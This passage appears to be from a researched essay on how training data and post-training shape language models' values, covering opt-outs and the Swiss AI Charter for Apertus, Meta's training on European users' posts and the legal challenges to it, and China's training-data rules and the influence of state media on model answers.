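In a companion experiment, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) measured how opt-outs affect a model's test scores. Its "data compliance gap" is the difference in scores between a model trained on everything and one trained only on text from sites that have not opted out. The researchers trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. The first model's data included the opted-out sites, the second's excluded them, and the third's also excluded 1,158 news publishers. This last exclusion removed about another 4% of the tokens and was meant to simulate a future in which every news publisher opts out.

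| Score (%) | All text | Opted-out sites removed | All listed news sites removed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Winogrande, one of the ten | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Questions about facts in New York Times articles | 28.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 |

The averages are almost identical. The model trained without opted-out text leads slightly only because of Winogrande, a test that asks whether a sentence refers to one person or thing or another, where guessing would score about 50%. On the other nine tests it averaged 41.1, against 41.4 for the model trained on everything. Models this small are also close to guessing on some of those nine. On one test with five answer options, all three models scored between 20% and 21%, so it could hardly have revealed a loss in performance.

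In narrower tests, the model trained without opted-out text was worse at recalling facts usually found in tables and lists, and at rejecting false claims written to deceive language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that science and medical sites supply much of the structured information and that newspapers help models reject false claims.

To test specific subjects, the researchers took a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without opted-out text and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the blocked medical sites. Adding these sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a shorter run, on a sixteenth or less of the text, adding them lowered the first score slightly and raised the second by only 0.6 points. Blocked medical text may therefore matter more to models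 trained for longer, which include every large commercial model. Adding the blocked news sites did not improve performance on questions based on Reuters articles.

News seems easy to replace because so much of it appears in more than one place. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times page. These documents made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% after the team removed the opted-out sites. Many of the remaining matches were articles republished on sites that had not opted out.

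This is good news for a developer that wants to respect opt-outs, but less good for the newspaper, because its refusal removed only part of its writing. A community could have the same problem with a song or story that visitors have posted elsewhere. Replacement text also preserves some things better than others. A rewritten election report can keep the date and result but drop the original writer's view of why the election mattered, and a test of facts would score both versions the same.

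All of these experiments measured the models' knowledge, and none tested their views on subjects such as family, religion or government. The mix of topics in the corpus barely changed, but it contained somewhat less news, science and technology and more personal blogging, and bloggers may well hold different opinions from journalists. Giving the same models a values questionnaire would directly test whether their values differ, although models with 1.5 billion parameters may answer too erratically to show a small difference.

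The results are also limited to English. No comparable experiment tests the effect of removing 4% of the text in other languages, and there is no version of Apertus trained with the deleted pages included for comparison. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap grows as models get larger or as more sites opt out.

Licence rules lowered scores more visibly in post-training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained an early version of the smaller model on the same instruction data before and after removing examples with unsuitable licences. The average of its thirteen English scores fell from 0.466 to 0.435. All of that drop came from two ways of scoring one general knowledge test, and the other eleven scores hardly changed on average. On a multiple-choice test of cultural knowledge, the model's score fell from 71.7% to 67.8%.

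### A charter for controversial questions

The team collected 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss court decisions, parliamentary debates, websites and Romansh text, but excluded them from pretraining to keep the process "as neutral as possible". The general web crawl was still not neutral, and it included many Swiss pages. Any deliberate effort to give the model Swiss values therefore had to come after pretraining.

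It came mainly from the Swiss AI Charter, which the team wrote in August 2025. The charter has eleven articles, runs to just over two pages, and draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus, federalism and respect for several languages and cultures. Some clauses, such as those on giving accurate answers and refusing dangerous requests, could appear in any company's guidelines. Others are more distinctive. Under Article 3, the AI should accept the legitimacy of several world-views and not take sides too soon. Under Article 7, it should prefer local and decentralised solutions, and favour "steady, careful steps" over abrupt or radical change.

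To find out whether the public agreed, the team surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through the online panel Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. About 88% passed an attention check, which leaves roughly 143 people. They read the full text of every article, in random order, presented as a hypothetical rule for chatbots like ChatGPT, and rated whether chatbots should follow each one on a five-point scale from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". The agreement rate below is the share of yes answers among all yes and no answers, so it excludes people who were neutral or unsure.

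| Article | Agreement rate | Answered "always/definitely yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Response quality | 99.4% | 75.2% |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning standards | 99.4% | 87.1% |
| 3. Respectful communication | 95.4% | 70.3% |
| 4. Preventing harm | 98.9% | 91.3% |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | 97.5% | 67.6% |
| 6. Professional competence boundaries | 92.6% | 61.8% |
| 7. Collective decision-making | 94.9% | 61.0% |
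| 8. Autonomy and personal boundaries | 96.4% | 72.6% |
| 9. Long-term orientation and sustainability | 93.6% | 59.5% |
| 10. Human agency | 96.7% | 70.2% |
| 11. AI identity and limits | 95.8% | 66.1% |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues give the average agreement rate as 97.3%, but the eleven figures average 96.4%. Agreement is very high by either figure. The researchers conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

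The survey does not support so strong a conclusion. Participants recruited through an online panel and a university laboratory are unlikely to be representative of the country. The articles are also hard to oppose, so people can agree with one and still disagree about how to apply it. Two people can both want a chatbot to prevent harm but disagree about whether advice on assisted dying is harmful. Respondents also gave only one answer per article, so someone who likes consensus but wants faster social change could not accept one clause of Article 7 and reject another.

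A second task, which asked respondents to rank the articles by importance, was more revealing because it made them choose. Knowledge and reasoning standards came first by a wide margin, and human agency and preventing harm also ranked high. Collective decision-making, long-term orientation and the resolution of value conflicts ranked lower. Respondents seem to have wanted an accurate and safe chatbot above all, and to have cared less about the articles that give the most guidance on handling disagreement.

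### How an AI judge applies the charter

The team used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for much of the process of training Apertus on the charter. Qwen first sorted prompts into controversial ones, where a person's ideology would shape the answer, and the rest. The team checked this sorting against 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities, and the best version agreed with them 73% of the time. The volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the prompts. With some additions from other datasets, the final collection had 72,698 controversial prompts and 380,537 others. A general-purpose scoring model handled the others, so the charter was never applied to controversial questions that Qwen missed.

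For each controversial prompt, five models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote candidate answers while playing invented characters or a persona based on the charter. Apertus added ten answers of its own. Qwen3-32B then read the whole charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9, without explaining itself, and compared the top five in pairs. Training used an answer's rank among Apertus's own attempts:

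$$R_q(x,y) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}\{R(x,y_j) \le R(x,y)\}$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_1$ to $y_{10}$ are the ten answers from Apertus. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. If an answer scores 7 and eight of the ten score 7 or less, its reward is 0.8. Training makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

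The invented characters bring a variety of outlooks into the candidate answers, but the scoring narrows that variety. An answer from any character scores well only if Qwen3-32B rates it as fitting the charter. Qwen3-32B was also one of the five models that wrote the candidates, and AI judges sometimes favour their own answers.

The team tested the judge by using Qwen3-32B to make good answers progressively worse, such as by adding false facts, spelling mistakes or contradictions, and checking whether the scores fell in the right order. This is a reasonable test of whether the judge detects poor quality, but it can't establish whether its scores reflect neutrality or respect as the Swiss respondents understand them, because a well-written answer can still be one-sided. To test that, the team would need to show people pairs of sound answers to a controversial question and compare their choices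 with the judge's. The residents in the survey approved the charter's wording, but nobody asked them about the answers it produced.

### One country's charter in more than a thousand languages

Any developer has to choose some rules for controversial questions, and most of the charter would be uncontroversial in most places. It is public, so critics can quote the clauses they object to. Its rules include not privileging one culture over another. The charter is a fairly good starting point for an Overton-pluralistic model, which presents the range of reasonable answers.

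But a preference for compromise is a political position. If a people wants its land back, Article 7 would nudge the model towards gradual steps and consensus with the current owners, which is an easier position to hold for those who have the land. The charter protects personal information and requires explicit consent to collect it, but has no clause on knowledge that belongs to a community. Swiss residents had little reason to notice the omission, whereas a Māori or Inuit group drafting its own charter would probably have started with such a clause.

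The charter is a poor fit for distributional pluralism, which calls for a model's answers to match the spread of views in a population. The judge holds every answer to the same standard, wherever the user lives. Agreement among about 143 people in Switzerland is not evidence of what Hausa or Quechua speakers think, even if many of them would approve of the same articles.

It is also uncertain how well the charter carries over to smaller languages. The main post-training data covers 149 languages, so for more than 1,600 others the model has to transfer what it learned elsewhere. In the team's safety checks, Apertus usually refused to confirm dangerous medical myths, but did so less reliably in languages with fewer resources. It could also be less reliably neutral or respectful in these languages. Its answers would then depend more on raw web text, much of it written by outsiders, than on the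 charter.

Other groups can replace the charter, since the model and post-training code are free to use. A community could write its own articles and run the same procedure on the smaller model for a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining. It would still need engineers, computing power and a judge that works well in its language, and many languages have no such judge. The Swiss team plans to invite other institutions and communities to revise the charter, which would help if they could change its priorities as well as its wording. Developers can also collect value judgments directly from the people a model is meant to serve.

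### Cultural knowledge and later versions

In the team's own tests of cultural knowledge, Apertus beat other fully open models, which have public training data and code, but trailed the best models with only their weights public. The larger Apertus averaged 61.5% on five multiple-choice tests, while Meta's Llama 3.3, which has the same number of parameters, averaged 69.6%. Despite Apertus's Swiss origin and charter, Llama also led by 74.3% to 67.2% on the test covering Swiss geography, history, politics and daily life in five languages. The models differ in far more than their treatment of opt-outs, so the gap can't be attributed to the deleted pages.

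Apertus translated Romansh better than Llama, which is consistent with its developers' work on Romansh data. Like the tests in Fan and colleagues' experiment, these tests all measure knowledge. A model can correctly name a Swiss or Nigerian festival without reflecting the outlook of the people who celebrate it.

Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that some early users called Apertus "unusable", but that it was downloaded four million times in its first year. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, a local company adapted a version for the canton of Ticino, which now uses it for its translations. In June 2026 the team released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *APERTVS.ai*.

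Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026, and regular updates are planned (CSCS, 2026). According to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the new version can process images and audio, and is better at reasoning and following instructions. The project's website, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, still lists respect for opt-outs among the model's features. Keeping that promise means rechecking robots.txt files for each new version to find owners who have opted out since the last one.

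Users may be the newest influence on the model's values. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to Lumo, its AI assistant. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that this gives the researchers direct feedback from real use for the first time. Users decide whether to send feedback, and the team intends to use it to improve Apertus, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Asking permission is consistent with the project's respect for opt-outs, but it also means the feedback comes from people who chose an assistant from a company known for privacy and then volunteered their opinions. They may not resemble the Swiss public or the speakers of the other thousand languages.

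## Meta's pause on training with European users' posts

The Apertus team learns from Lumo users' conversations only if the users volunteer feedback. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, chose instead to train on Europeans' public posts unless the user filled in a form to object. Regulators delayed this for almost a year. Meta's main defence was that the delay would harm Europeans, because models not trained on their posts would misunderstand them.

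### From pause to restart

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, needs the data to pursue it, and does not override the rights of the people concerned. Those people may then object. In March 2024, Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, that it planned to rely on this provision to train its language models. According to Meta's account of the plan, *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024), from 22 May the company sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails linking to an objection form.

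In June, the privacy group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, asked regulators in 11 countries to stop Meta from training AI on users' posts. The Norwegian Consumer Council joined in, and its *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* (2024) calls the objection process "deliberately cumbersome". On 14 June, Meta announced a pause at the Irish regulator's request. It also kept its chatbot, Meta AI, out of Europe, saying that without local information it could offer only "a second-rate experience".

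Ireland's Data Protection Commission then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for an opinion. According to Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), the board's December 2024 opinion "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". The commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) describes the opinion more modestly, as general criteria for regulators to apply. Meta still had to revise its plan. It gave users longer notice, simplified the form and made sure it worked inside the apps and in every European country, which suggests the 2024 form had not.

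Meta began training on 27 May 2025. *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (HmbBfDI, 2025), a guide from Hamburg's data protection authority, explains what Meta could use. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), a critique by a German law professor, adds details from Meta's privacy policy and a later version of the form.

| Material | Used for training | What a user could do |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' public posts, comments, photos, videos and captions, including old ones | Yes | Object, or make the posts private |
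| Questions and other messages to Meta AI | Yes | Nothing in May 2025, according to the HmbBfDI; object, according to the form in September |
| Private messages | Only if someone in the chat shares them with Meta's AI | Rely on the other people in the chat |
| Posts with restricted visibility | No | |
| Public content from accounts of under-18s | No | |

An objection applies only to future training, and the HmbBfDI warns that it cannot undo what a model has already learned. Meta also releases its Llama models for anyone to download, and noyb points out that the company can hardly recall those copies.

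### Courts refuse to stop the training

A German consumer association applied for an injunction two weeks before the restart. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne heard the case on 22 May 2025 and refused the injunction the next day. The Express Tribune (2025) quotes the court as saying that Meta was pursuing "a legitimate end" and could use the data "even without the consent of those affected". The Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) had argued that month that Meta had shown neither that it needed the data nor that its interest outweighed users' rights.

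The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, religion, politics and sexuality, unless people have "manifestly made" it public. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the judges counted a public post as enough. If a post reveals such information about someone else, they thought the protection applied only once that person asked for removal. A woman whose cousin writes publicly about her illness would therefore have to find the post and ask for removal. The judges were unsure of this point and said they would refer it to the EU's highest court if the case went to a full trial.

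Pesch criticises the court for relying on informal statements by a Meta manager and on a one-page statement the Irish regulator issued the night before the hearing. In it, the regulator lists Meta's improvements and promises further monitoring, but does not declare the training lawful. According to two people who attended, Hamburg's regulator raised serious concerns at the hearing and announced an urgent procedure against Meta. After the ruling, Hamburg's regulator dropped the procedure in favour of a consistent European position. In August a court in Schleswig dismissed a Dutch foundation's application because it saw no urgency, although Meta had by then been training for more than two months.

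Both cases sought interim orders, so neither settled whether the training is lawful. In November 2026, Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026) reported that a complaint in Ireland was still pending. On its list of lawsuits, which includes a June 2026 case against another company, noyb still marks its own injunction against Meta's AI training as "Planned".

Meta also tried to extend its rights beyond its own platforms. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes new terms for business accounts, announced that October, which allowed Meta to train on content from websites linked to an account. After protests, Meta removed the word "train", limited the use to advertising and business products, and postponed the change from 30 October to 20 November. Euronews' *Norwegian media sue Meta over plans to use their journalism for AI* (2026) reports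 that publishers in Norway went to court. They feared that Meta would take every article, including those behind paywalls. According to Digi.no, a district court barred Meta from applying the change until there is a final ruling on whether it is lawful.

### What posts might teach a model

In 2024, Fratta argued that without Europeans' public content, Meta's models would not "accurately understand important regional languages, cultures or trending topics". In its 2025 announcement, Meta added to this list dialects, very local knowledge, and the ways different countries use humour and sarcasm.

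The launch of Meta AI weakens this argument. Meta said in June 2024 that it could not launch the chatbot in Europe without local information, but it launched it there in March 2025, two months before it began training on European users' posts. Its models may have improved enough by then, or legal uncertainty may have mattered more than quality. Either way, Meta evidently considered a chatbot trained without those posts good enough to offer to Europeans.

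Meta's models had other European text to learn from. The HmbBfDI notes that Meta had already trained on public web data and on information licensed from other companies, though it gives no breakdown by language. Llama 3.3, which Meta released during the pause, outscored Apertus on questions about Switzerland. News sites and encyclopedias cover most facts of that kind. Apertus was better at translating Romansh, but its developers achieved that without using Facebook posts.

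Posts probably contain things that articles lack. Cypriot newspapers, for example, use standard Greek, while many Cypriots write to friends in dialect. Comment threads contain jokes and arguments by people who would never write for a newspaper, and their style is closer to how people write to a chatbot. They may also show how someone defends a view on marriage or immigration to a neighbour who disagrees, which a pluralistic model could use. For trending topics, however, a search tool would serve users better than posts in a training corpus, because training ends before a model is released and the topics soon change.

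Even if no users objected to training on their posts, public posts would be an unrepresentative sample of Europeans. The sample would include posts from businesses, politicians and people who want a wide audience, but leave out everyone who writes only for friends.

To measure what the posts add, Meta could train the same model with and without them, much as Fan and colleagues did with opted-out web pages. Comparing a Llama model from before the restart with a later one would be less informative, because developers change many other things between versions. Neither of Meta's announcements gives a test score in any European language to support its claim. A model that interpreted every Cypriot joke correctly might still give family advice that few Cypriots would agree with.

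Meta's critics have a weak argument here too. The noyb campaigners note that OpenAI and the French company Mistral build better models without social media data. This fairly answers any claim that AI training in general depends on such posts, but a top-ranked model can still be bad at Cypriot dialect. Pesch also thinks it plausible that several leading models have learned from public posts on LinkedIn and X.

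### Who objects, and who stays in by default

The campaigners wanted Meta to ask for consent, and argued that if 10% of users agreed, Meta would have enough data to learn Europe's languages. A few months later, noyb (2025) published a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany that it had commissioned from the Gallup Institute. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. Some of the others may not have cared, but the result is hard to read as tacit consent.

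The 7% is also less than the 10% that noyb had called sufficient. Of the 274 million EU users in noyb's count, 7% would be about 19 million people, which is probably plenty for German or French. For a language with 300,000 users on the platforms, it would be 21,000 people, many of whom may rarely post. In the survey, 10% of men and 4% of women wanted Meta to use their data, so if the platforms had equal numbers of each, the volunteers would also be mostly men, at about 71%.

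An objection form keeps far more people in the data, but it favours those who know about it. In the survey, 27% of users had not heard of Meta's plans. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people over 60, 48% remembered Meta informing them, compared with 21% of those aged 16 to 30.

Suppose half of those who remembered then objected, and these two age groups were equally large. Then 24% of the older group and 10.5% of the younger would leave, and the older group's share of the remaining users would fall from 50% to 46%. This distortion is much smaller than the one between men and women under a consent rule. On these figures, the form would give Meta a more representative set of posts than a consent rule would, but only by including millions of people who never knew they had a choice. By noyb's estimate, 68.5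 million EU users had not heard of the plans, though this extrapolates from German data, and awareness may differ in other countries.

Users who object are probably warier of large companies and more concerned about privacy than other users, so a model trained on everyone else's posts could learn a more trusting attitude than Europeans as a whole have. Meta's announcements don't include the number of objections, which researchers would need to estimate the size of this effect.

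In Meta's favour, users do not have to give reasons on the 2025 form, and they had over a year to find it. Pesch, otherwise a severe critic, grants that Meta gave users more say than its rivals did. Users of X mostly learned from a viral post that the company was already training its model Grok on their tweets.

The form gives users much less protection from what other people post about them. An objection covers only content from the user's own accounts, so a friend's photo or a stranger's comment about that user stays in the training data unless the person who posted it also objects. The HmbBfDI suggests asking that person to object or delete the post. People without an account can use a separate form, which requires more details and supporting documents. Tobias Judin of Norway's data protection authority told Digi.no that it is nearly impossible to be sure one's personal data stays out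 of the training data, even after deleting both accounts.

Letting users object could widen the representational gap for a minority. If many Roma residents of a town objected to the use of their posts, but neighbours who complain about them online did not, the model would be trained on the complaints but few of the replies. A consent rule would have the same flaw if Meta asked only the person who posts.

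### Brazil's order and users without a form

Brazil's data protection authority acted more forcefully than Ireland's. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to suspend its new privacy policy or pay 50,000 reais a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*. Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Prevents Meta from Using People to Power Its AI* (2024) quotes the authority's warning of "serious and irreparable damage" to people's rights. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Data protection authorities and AI* (2024) explains that the authority also rejected Meta's claim of a legitimate interest, partly because the data included sensitive information.

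Meta responded by withdrawing generative AI tools from Brazil, including some that people used to make WhatsApp stickers, according to a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The authority lifted the suspension on 30 August. In return, Meta agreed to send users clear information about the training and their right to object, according to Digital Policy Alert. Brazil's suspension lasted two months and the EU's pause more than eleven, but after both, users who didn't want Meta to train on their posts had to object. Ronaldo Lemos, of a Rio de Janeiro think tank, told Fortune (2024) that Brazil had punished Meta for being the only large technology company to announce its plans in advance, and that others would now disclose less.

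Britain's regulator had also asked for a pause in June 2024, and Meta resumed there within months after changing its objection process. In many other places Meta did not stop. Its 2025 announcement said it had trained its models this way for other regions "since launch". When Cole opened Meta's privacy settings from the United States in October 2026, the option to object did not appear. The Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua reported that month, in *Персональні дані для штучного інтелекту Meta* ("Personal data for Meta's artificial intelligence"), that accounts registered in Ukraine did not have the option either.

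These differences in users' rights may also have affected whose version of a language the models learned during the pause. Most Spanish speakers live in Latin America, so if Meta was using posts from Mexico and Argentina, its models could still learn informal Spanish, but not from people in Spain. Mexicans would have contributed much of that Spanish, whether or not they wanted to. Nearly all Finnish speakers live in the EU, so Meta had no comparable source of Finnish posts elsewhere. If Meta is right about what posts teach a model, Finns therefore had the most to lose from the pause.

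## China's training-data rules and the influence of its state media

European regulators paused Meta's training to protect the people who had written the posts. Chinese rules on training data protect personal information too, but they also restrict content, including political content. A company that offers a chatbot in China must check both the training data and the chatbot's answers. Foreign companies can ignore these rules outside China, but much of the Chinese text they train on comes from a web where the Chinese government censors content and publishes its own.

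### Publishing, training and answering

The main regulation, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect that August. It covers services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts research that never reaches the public. Providers must "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and, as the Communist Party understands it, democracy. Article 4 bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or contains ethnic hatred, obscenity or false information. Article 7 requires providers to get training data from lawful sources, have a legal basis such as consent for using personal information, and take steps to improve the data's "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity".

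The government's stated aims are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. The scholars Zou and Zhang think the measures focus particularly on the safety and security of content.

Chinese rules can affect a model's values by three routes.

| Route | Main rules | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
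| What people may publish | Bans on 11 kinds of "illegal" and limits on 9 kinds of "unhealthy" online content; government directives to print scripted news | Websites, newspapers and internet users in China |
| What may enter a corpus | Checks on every source, filtering, and a mix of domestic and foreign data | Companies offering generative AI to the mainland public |
| What a released model may say | Tests of answers and refusals; a duty to stop illegal output and correct the model | The same companies |

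China also limits what data may leave the country. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 generally requires a company sending personal data abroad to pass an official security assessment, obtain a certification or sign a standard contract with the recipient. Companies holding data on very large numbers of people must store it in China. These limits make it hard for foreign developers to obtain Chinese users' chats and ratings. Article 20 of the interim measures also lets regulators take technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules, so foreign developers may have few mainland users to learn from. These rules don't stop foreign developers from crawling public web pages, so they can learn from what people in China are allowed to publish, but much less from how people there question or correct a chatbot in private.

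### The 5% limit

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) sets out the detailed requirements in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it. The standard is officially only recommended, but it supports the assessments and filings that the interim measures require of any service able to influence public opinion, so ignoring it would be risky for a company.

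Before collecting from a source, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the company may not collect from that source. It must sample again after collection and discard the source if the share exceeds 5%. A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or a whole open dataset. The standard lists 29 relevant risks. Eight concern socialist core values, nine concern discrimination, and the other twelve cover matters such as copyright, defamation and privacy.

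Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts, mostly about work, parenting and local news, and the checks flag 600 of them. The 5% limit removes the whole forum, including the 9,400 posts that weren't flagged, whereas filtering post by post would remove only the 600. If people on outspoken forums also have different views on parenting, the corpus loses those views too. The effect resembles selective withdrawal, except that the writers didn't choose it.

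Companies must also filter all the data they keep. Assessors manually check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. Each company must maintain a list of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks under socialist core values, and update it weekly. Keyword filtering is imprecise, because an article advocating Tibetan independence and one opposing it will use many of the same words.

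The rule on mixing sources is vaguer. Each language needs several sources, and a company that uses foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. The standard gives no ratio, and a corpus with no foreign data also passes. "Foreign" means from outside the mainland, so it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, which produce much of the Chinese-language writing that is free to criticise the Party. The rule may still be partly meant to broaden the training data. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated several of these documents, read *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), by China's cybersecurity standards committee TC260, as requiring more foreign-language content.

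An intermediate version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), barred companies from training on any information that the authorities block under cybersecurity rules. This would seem to cover Chinese Wikipedia. The training-data chapter of the 2025 standard has no such clause, though the content filters could remove much of the same material.

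Other provisions would be familiar in Europe. Companies may not collect pages that a robots.txt file disallows, and they must let users opt out of having their chats used for training within four clicks. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China train on users' chats unless the users opt out.

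The rules' political categories are harder to defend than those covering racist abuse or leaked medical records. A defender could say that few people would mind losing such abuse or records, and that every developer filters its data, as the Apertus team did for toxic language. But CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, a translation of a draft companion standard, notes that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Party rule. The government is withholding the words of people who wanted others to read them, unlike Indigenous peoples and site owners, who withhold their own.

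### Tests that discourage refusing everything

The standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 risks. These are the same 29 plus two about inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A company also needs a set of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse to answer and another of at least 500 that it must not refuse. The second set covers China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups and history.

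A chatbot that declines every political question would therefore fail. It has to answer some questions about China's political system without harming the national image. This gives developers a reason to train an acceptable account into the model instead of relying on refusals. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

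### From two encyclopedias to the Chinese web

Before chatbots became popular, researchers had measured how censored text affects Chinese-language software. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts compared word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. They trained one set on Baidu Baike, a censored encyclopedia run by the Chinese company Baidu, and another on Chinese Wikipedia. The two sets associated terms such as democracy, freedom and collective action with very different adjectives. These differences affected how a program using the embeddings classified news headlines as positive or negative.

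The two encyclopedias also differ in size and contributors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of censorship. But it showed that a developer's choice between two ordinary-looking reference works could introduce political attitudes into a program unrelated to politics.

Yang and Roberts later joined a larger project on language models. The resulting paper, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Nature in May 2026 and reports six linked studies. The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

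The team looked for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus based on Common Crawl, with about 189 million documents. It compared pairs of documents by the five-word sequences they share:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ list how often each sequence occurs in the two documents. If each document has 100 different sequences and they share 20, the similarity is 0.2, the threshold for a match. Just over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Among those that mentioned soccer or the weather, the share was near the average.

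Waight and colleagues describe the overall figure as 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison is lopsided because it counts state text wherever it was copied but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied text from both, text from state-coordinated media was still 12 times as common.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so blocking all of those domains would remove about 370,000 documents and leave some 2.7 million. Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem either. CulturaX had already been deduplicated, but it still contained pages that copy only part of an article.

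Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the second study tested finished models for traces of state-coordinated media. The team chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of that media, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. This is good evidence that the models were trained on the material, but the test can't show how much of their training data came from state-coordinated media or whether that material changed the opinions they express.

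### Scripted news changes a model's answers

The third study provides the clearest causal evidence. Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with almost no Chinese in its training data, and continued pretraining separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects and from similar dates, and general web text without state-coordinated material. They then gave every copy the same English post-training and asked it 144 questions about China.

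After the model was retrained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. After 64,000, the answers clearly differed in content. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the retrained model described China as a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy".

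The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so, so part of the change came from training on Chinese text in general, and scripted news added to it. The 80% figure is the share of comparisons won, with 50% meaning no difference. It measures how often an answer became more favourable, but not by how much.

The experiment differs from commercial training in ways that probably exaggerate the effect. The team trained the model on the scripted articles last, and documents used late in training tend to influence a model more. The training data also contained little other Chinese text to offset them. The team got similar results with Llama 3.1, a newer model, but nobody outside the large companies can run the same test on a leading model from the start of its training.

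The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean. Models break text into tokens, and these languages share some tokens with the simplified Chinese used on the mainland. People in Taiwan write in traditional characters, so a foreign chatbot's answers to them could partly reflect text written under the Chinese government, which claims their island.

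### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. To test this, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, translated each pair of answers into one language, and had nine research assistants judge them without knowing which language each prompt was in. On average, 75.3% of the assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

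When another language model judged the answers, the Chinese answer won 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company had the larger gap. The pattern also held in a fifth study that used real people's questions, including 822 from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In a sample of the political requests in that collection, half were for help writing text such as school essays, so any slant could end up in work that users submit as their own.

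These audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China even without government direction. The Llama experiment makes it likely that state media contributes to the difference, but it can't show how much.

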